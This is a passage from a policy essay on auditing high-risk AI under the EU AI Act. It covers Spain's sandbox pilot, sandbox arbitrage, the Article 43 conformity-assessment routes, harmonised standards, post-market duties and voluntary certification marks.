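| Machinery and health products | Several systems, including an automated telephone service that monitors patients |

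The agencies help participants work on meeting the Act's requirements, and the lessons go into technical guides for everyone else. Applicants may worry about showing their algorithms to an authority that also deals with their competitors, so the rules provide permanent confidentiality for business plans, trade secrets and intellectual property.

The guides are the pilot's main public result. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, reports that AESIA drew on the first group's experience to publish them in December 2025. They help with the first problem that Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors left open, because guides written after work on a dozen real systems are a step towards an audit procedure that others can repeat. They are weaker evidence on the second problem, since they can show that AESIA learned something but not that the credit tool or the facial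 recognition system would pass an independent audit. The pilot also ran before the high-risk duties applied, so no participant has yet had to defend the results in a real conformity assessment.

### The rest of the EU

Elsewhere progress has been slow. In the latest EU-wide count, made by Ahern in the summer of 2025 and repeated by Marcelin, one country had a working sandbox, five were setting one up, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not made their plans public. (These figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states.) More sandboxes may well have opened since. Germany has simulated the procedure, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, and the Czech Republic has made its standards agency responsible for its sandbox.

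The original deadline for opening national sandboxes was 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed it to 2 August 2027. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer its first applicants, they will hear on 2 November 2027. That would leave them one month before the high-risk duties start for Annex III systems under the European Parliament's timetable, and few could complete a serious test in that time.

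States have also had to plan without the Commission's detailed rules. The Commission published a draft implementing regulation in December 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The draft gives small firms priority and free entry but lets authorities recover costs from larger companies (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*). It was still a draft on 6 March, when the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on it. In July the Omnibus added to what the regulation must cover, including the role of data protection authorities in running sandboxes. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

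The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems that the office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That could spare the largest developers from dealing with several national authorities. A small firm selling credit software would still depend on its national sandbox.

### Shopping for a lenient sandbox

Ahern sees two dangers in leaving sandboxes to 27 countries. National authorities might interpret the same article differently, so that a bias test good enough in one country fails in another. Firms might then practise "sandbox arbitrage" and apply where they expect the most lenient supervision. Countries have a motive to be lenient, because a popular sandbox attracts AI companies. Differences in money and staff could have a similar effect even if no government intends it, since an authority without engineers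 will probably find fewer faults. Its advice might also conflict with the technical standards, most of which are still unfinished.

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors anticipated part of this in their 2023 paper, which calls for sandboxes to be standardised across borders and jurisdictions and says that governments must balance EU coordination against national procedures. They treat standardisation as a matter of method, because results from different places are hard to compare if the tests differ. Ahern's argument about incentives strengthens theirs, since it suggests that national differences won't simply fade as authorities gain experience and could grow as countries compete for applicants.

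Article 58 might even increase the temptation, because it requires participation in any national sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the Union. This saves firms from repeating their work in every country, but it also lets them use a report from a lenient sandbox throughout the Union. Mutual recognition is safe only if the tests behind the reports are similar. In its draft regulation, the European Commission cites avoiding fragmentation as a reason for common rules, but rules on fees and application forms won't be enough. The authorities would need to agree on details such as which groups to compare in a bias test and how large a gap requires an explanation.

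Arbitrage is so far a prediction, which Ahern bases on financial regulation and on uneven enforcement of data protection law. Only one AI sandbox was running at the time of her survey, so providers could not have chosen between sandboxes. They also have limited reason to seek out a lenient one as long as an exit report gives no presumption of conformity. If the EU adds that presumption, as some scholars propose, they will have more reason to do so, and common tests will become more urgent.

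In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field, and on 4 December the member states agreed on a set of principles, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles accept temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which brings them closer than Article 57 to the "derogation" of the 2023 paper. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and thinks it could help build a shared European culture of innovation. However, the proposal is not binding, and common tests would be more useful to AI auditors than a shared culture.

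### Could every high-risk system go through one?

Sandboxes are unlikely to become the general route for auditing high-risk AI, at least in their present form. Spain admitted 12 systems in its first round. If all 27 member states ran a round of that size every year, they would handle 324 systems annually, across eight areas of use and many kinds of product. Financial sandboxes have had the same limitation, and Ahern notes that they need a great deal of staff time to help a few selected participants.

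Voluntary entry is a more serious weakness for accountability. A firm that suspects its model discriminates has good reason to avoid an authority that can stop the test and must tell the AI Office when it does. Large companies may decide that lawyers and technical standards will get them to market sooner. The systems that do enter will therefore be unrepresentative of those on sale, and probably better. The scheme Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors propose can work as a general check only if sandbox testing is mandatory, and the Act doesn't make it so.

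Making sandboxes compulsory would require much more than a change of wording. Authorities would need enough engineers and lawyers to test every system within a fixed time, or delays would keep systems off the market. They would also need to publish the tests and pass marks, because firms that are required to enter must be able to predict the result and appeal against it. The result would have to count as all or part of the conformity assessment, or firms would pay for the same check twice. Officials who had advised on a system's design could not judge it, because they would be assessing their own work. The sandbox would then amount to a licensing authority like those for medicines. For most AI, the EU deliberately chose a lighter model in which providers themselves show that their products comply.

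More realistically, the EU could require sandbox tests only for a few uses where mistakes do grave harm and outsiders can see little, such as facial recognition by the police, and leave entry voluntary for the rest. The voluntary sandboxes could then concentrate on developing tests on a small number of real systems and publishing them for auditors who work outside the sandboxes, as Spain's pilot has begun to do.

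## Conformity assessment and monitoring after release

All high-risk systems will need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, though few will go through a sandbox. In most cases the provider will carry out the assessment alone, but Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors want more independent checks.

### The two routes in Article 43

Under internal control, the provider checks its own system against the Act. Otherwise, a notified body carries out the assessment, examining the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Which procedure applies depends on what the system is used for.

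| High-risk use | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider may do so if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, failing those, common specifications issued by the Commission; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, such as credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment | The provider |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, usually a notified body |

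Article 43 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lets providers choose any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

A firm that sells credit software therefore never needs a notified body. The diagram in the 2023 paper shows notified bodies at the pre-market stage without separating the two routes, so it suggests more outside scrutiny than most high-risk systems will get. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

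### From technical file to CE marking

Suppose the software firm in the credit example wants to sell its model to banks. It has to take six steps:

1. Write the technical file, which covers the model's purpose, design, data, tests and risks, and includes a plan for monitoring after release. The Omnibus simplifies this paperwork for small and some mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
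2. Set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports.
3. Carry out internal control. The firm checks that its quality system meets the Act, that the file shows compliance with Articles 9 to 15, and that its design process and monitoring match the file.
4. Sign the EU declaration of conformity, which makes the firm responsible for compliance, and keep it with the file for ten years.
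5. Add the CE marking, in digital form if the product is software.
6. Register itself and the model in the EU database.

The other route replaces step 3 with an assessment by a notified body, which can ask for training data and run its own tests. The certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I products. While it is valid, the body periodically audits the quality system. The Act therefore already provides for repeated independent assessment, but only for a minority of high-risk systems.

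Under internal control, no outsider has to read the technical file before the system is sold, but the authorities can demand it later. A refused loan applicant can see only the database entry, which briefly describes the model's purpose, inputs and logic.

### Two procedures for doing the work

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors recommend capAI as one of the most complete guides to conformity assessment. Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford and Bologna published it in 2022 for the draft Act. It covers the design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement of an AI system, and the provider completes an internal review at each of these five stages. The provider also prepares a datasheet for the EU database and can publish a scorecard for customers. This makes self-assessment more orderly, but the provider still judges its own answers.

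The other procedure comes from the AI roadmap of the German standards organisations DIN and DKE. The 2023 paper lists its five steps without explaining them: calibration, inspection, audit, validation and verification. In the usual vocabulary of conformity assessment, these are different kinds of check and need not follow that order. For the invented credit model, they might look like this:

| Check | Example |
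|---|---|
| Calibration: compare the measuring tool with a known reference | Run the bias test on artificial data with a gap of known size |
| Inspection: examine the product itself | See whether postcode is among the model's inputs |
| Audit: review procedures and records | See whether a named person approved each change |
| Validation: show that the product suits its intended use | Test whether the scores predict missed payments among this bank's customers |
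| Verification: confirm that the product meets a stated requirement | Time the model to see whether it returns a score within five seconds |

Calibration is the easiest of these to neglect, and a faulty bias test can pass a biased model any number of times.

### One standard so far

Both routes rely on harmonised standards. The first such standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The European Parliament note lists the others as still in development.

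EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. It doesn't specify how large a gap between men's and women's approval rates a credit firm needs to explain. The missing standards matter most for questions like this.

If the high-risk duties applied today, the shortage of standards would also force a facial recognition firm to go to a notified body, unless the Commission had issued common specifications. Such a firm may assess itself only if it has applied standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A credit firm would assess itself in any case, without a harmonised standard for accuracy or bias. Self-assessment would be the rule in seven of the eight high-risk areas at the time when providers had the least guidance.

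The process for developing the standards is also disputed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters because a committee that sets the limit for a bias test makes a decision about fairness as well as a technical one.

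### Why medicine needs its own tests

Section 6.4 of the 2023 paper uses healthcare to illustrate that even a complete set of general standards would leave much to decide in each field. Its main example is the blueprint of the Coalition for Health AI, a US group. Under the blueprint, which follows the American standards agency NIST on this point, organisations should map, measure, manage and govern risks. Medical AI should also be useful, safe, accountable and transparent, explainable, fair, secure, and protective of privacy.

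Articles 9 to 15 do not directly require a system to be useful. A program that predicts sepsis could pass a test of accuracy but help nobody if it raises the alarm only after doctors have begun treatment.

Accuracy means different things in different fields. Two programs might screen 10,000 people for skin cancer, of whom 100 have it. Program A misses 20 cancers and raises 100 false alarms, so it is right 98.8% of the time. Program B misses 5 cancers and raises 495 false alarms, so it is right 95% of the time. A would score higher on a general test of accuracy, but many doctors would choose B, because a false alarm usually leads to a further examination while a missed cancer can be fatal. Someone who knows the field has to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable to detect one more cancer.

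Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors conclude that the steps for a given field "often remain under-specified" and that each field needs its own risk tools and conformity assessments. Three years later, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) make a similar complaint about the Act in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that has general tests for each type of system, with annexes that adapt them to particular sectors.

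A worked example by Galdon Clavell and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of test. It uses published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to measure how often the model revealed an email address that someone had given it earlier. When the prompt contained no examples of such a disclosure, the model revealed the address in 0% of trials, so a provider that ran only this test could have truthfully reported no leaks. With one example the figure was 51%, and with three it was 84%. They grade the model on its worst result and give it an E, the lowest mark.

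### Duties after release

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after the sale, throughout the system's life, following the plan in its technical file. For the credit model, a sensible plan would be to compare approval rates and missed payments for men and women every few months, since a model trained when interest rates were low may do badly when they rise.

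The provider often depends on the deployer for these data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months and report problems. The software firm can therefore put the comparison of approval rates in its instructions. The monitoring duty is weaker for banks, because a bank that follows financial rules on internal governance is treated as having met it.

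Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a credit model can therefore count. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. Because a firm can't report discrimination it hasn't looked for, the quality of the reports depends on its monitoring.

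A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. A substantial change to the system requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers of systems that keep learning can therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in advance. This is practical, but it gives them a reason to describe those changes as broadly as they can.

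A deployer can also become the provider. Article 25 names three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system, though a contract may divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the use becomes high-risk, as when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

The 2023 paper gives a similar example of someone using ChatGPT for a new purpose. In these cases the original provider must supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Without this help, the employer would take on a provider's duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

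### Who should check, and how often

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors go beyond this when they call for assessment "periodically performed by independent and impartial assessment bodies". They give little argument for it, but there is a good one. A provider that assesses its own system chooses the tests and profits when the system passes. The people harmed may never notice, since a refused applicant, for example, sees only one decision and not the approval rates. Systems and their surroundings also change, so even an honest assessment goes out of date.

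There is also a serious case for self-assessment. The provider knows its system best and can test every update as soon as it is ready, while an outsider sees the system only occasionally. Outside checks also cost money. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that verification would cost a supplier €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. At that rate, yearly checks over five years would cost 9% to 22% of the system's price.

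Assessors are scarce too. The Commission argued in 2021 that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and the European Union admits in the Omnibus that member states were late to set up their conformity assessment frameworks. The history of medical device regulation suggests that such a system takes a long time to build. Notified bodies have assessed medical devices for decades, yet the Commission was still issuing procedural rules for their assessments in May 2026, as Roy (2026) reports in *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments*.

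The provider's knowledge of its system justifies letting it run most of the tests, but not letting it make the final decision on conformity. An independent body could repeat a sample of the tests and add some of its own, which would cost less than a full assessment. For credit scoring, recruitment and exam marking, this could happen every four years, the same period that a notified body's certificate lasts. The Commission could begin with one of these areas, using its existing power under Article 43, and add others as assessors become available.

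Formal independence would not be enough, because providers choose and pay their notified bodies, and a strict one may lose customers. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while the notified body TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company hid the silicone before inspections it knew were coming. AI assessors would need to make unannounced checks on live systems and publish how they grade them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish the thresholds for their worked example but keep most of the others private, which makes their grades hard to check or contest.

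### The 2025 Granada paper

Four of Díaz-Rodríguez's five co-authors from 2023 returned to these questions, without her, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025). The paper keeps the 2023 definition of a responsible AI system and adds what should happen before and after the audit.

Before the audit, developers should define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. For instance, a credit model built for salaried workers in Spain should warn its user or withhold a score when an applicant is of a type that was rare in its training data. A separate section on data quality includes the rule that a system making decisions on a given date should be trained only on data available by then. Otherwise its test results will look better than its performance in use.

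Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat certification, which follows the audit, as the goal of the process. Monitoring comes next. If monitoring reveals a problem, the developers analyse it, revise the conditions of use or the data, and submit the redesigned system to a new audit. This is stricter than the Act, which requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

The paper ends with ten lessons. Most are general, such as the value of inclusivity and agile rules. The most practical is that auditors need agreed metrics, the lack of which was already a problem in 2023. The paper also repeats, almost unchanged, the two problems with sandboxes that the earlier paper left open.

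The latest version, from January 2026, has a new title, *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, first posted in 2025). It organises the framework around five dimensions: domain definition, trustworthy design, auditability, accountability and governance. It puts more emphasis on how these dimensions affect one another, so that a fault found after release leads back to the design. Adapting the framework to particular sectors remains future work.

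### Quality marks and trust

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues expect people to trust certified systems more. The 2023 paper also expressed hope for voluntary marks and discussed two, one of which is IEEE CertifAIEd. In this scheme, run by the international engineering association IEEE, authorised assessors review a system's privacy, bias, transparency and accountability. The accountability criteria cover what helps and hinders accountability in a system and the organisation behind it (IEEE, 2022).

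The other was a Spanish national seal for the quality and security of AI. The government planned to set the technical criteria with industry, provide software for self-assessment and let several companies award the seal. It is unclear what became of it. The Spanish certifier AENOR offers a separate mark. AENOR's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Certification* describes ten commitments that an organisation can customise, so the mark reflects a company's intentions more than how any particular system behaves.

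Voluntary marks can encourage good practice before the law applies, but they do not replace a conformity assessment. *RAI Certification*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, warns that certification can be costly and slow, competing schemes may be inconsistent, and people may not trust the certifier.

The 2023 paper cites a deeper objection from Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. They argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that experts approving a system judge only whether its risks are acceptable. They add that the EU knows little about what makes people trust public bodies that use AI, that hidden psychological factors affect which risks people accept, and that impartial intermediaries are needed.

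Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors reply by repeating their claim that regulation can produce consensus, despite these "curves in the road". This doesn't answer the objection, because people can agree on a rule and still have no good reason to trust a system that satisfies it. Their call for independent, repeated assessment is a better reply, since it would supply the impartial intermediaries that Laux and his colleagues find missing.

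The objection is even stronger against internal control, where no official approves the system. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, and the provider judges whether it is. The CE marking on a credit model would therefore mean that the seller considers its own product safe enough. An applicant would have more reason to trust the model if an independent body had recently checked its real approval rates and published them.
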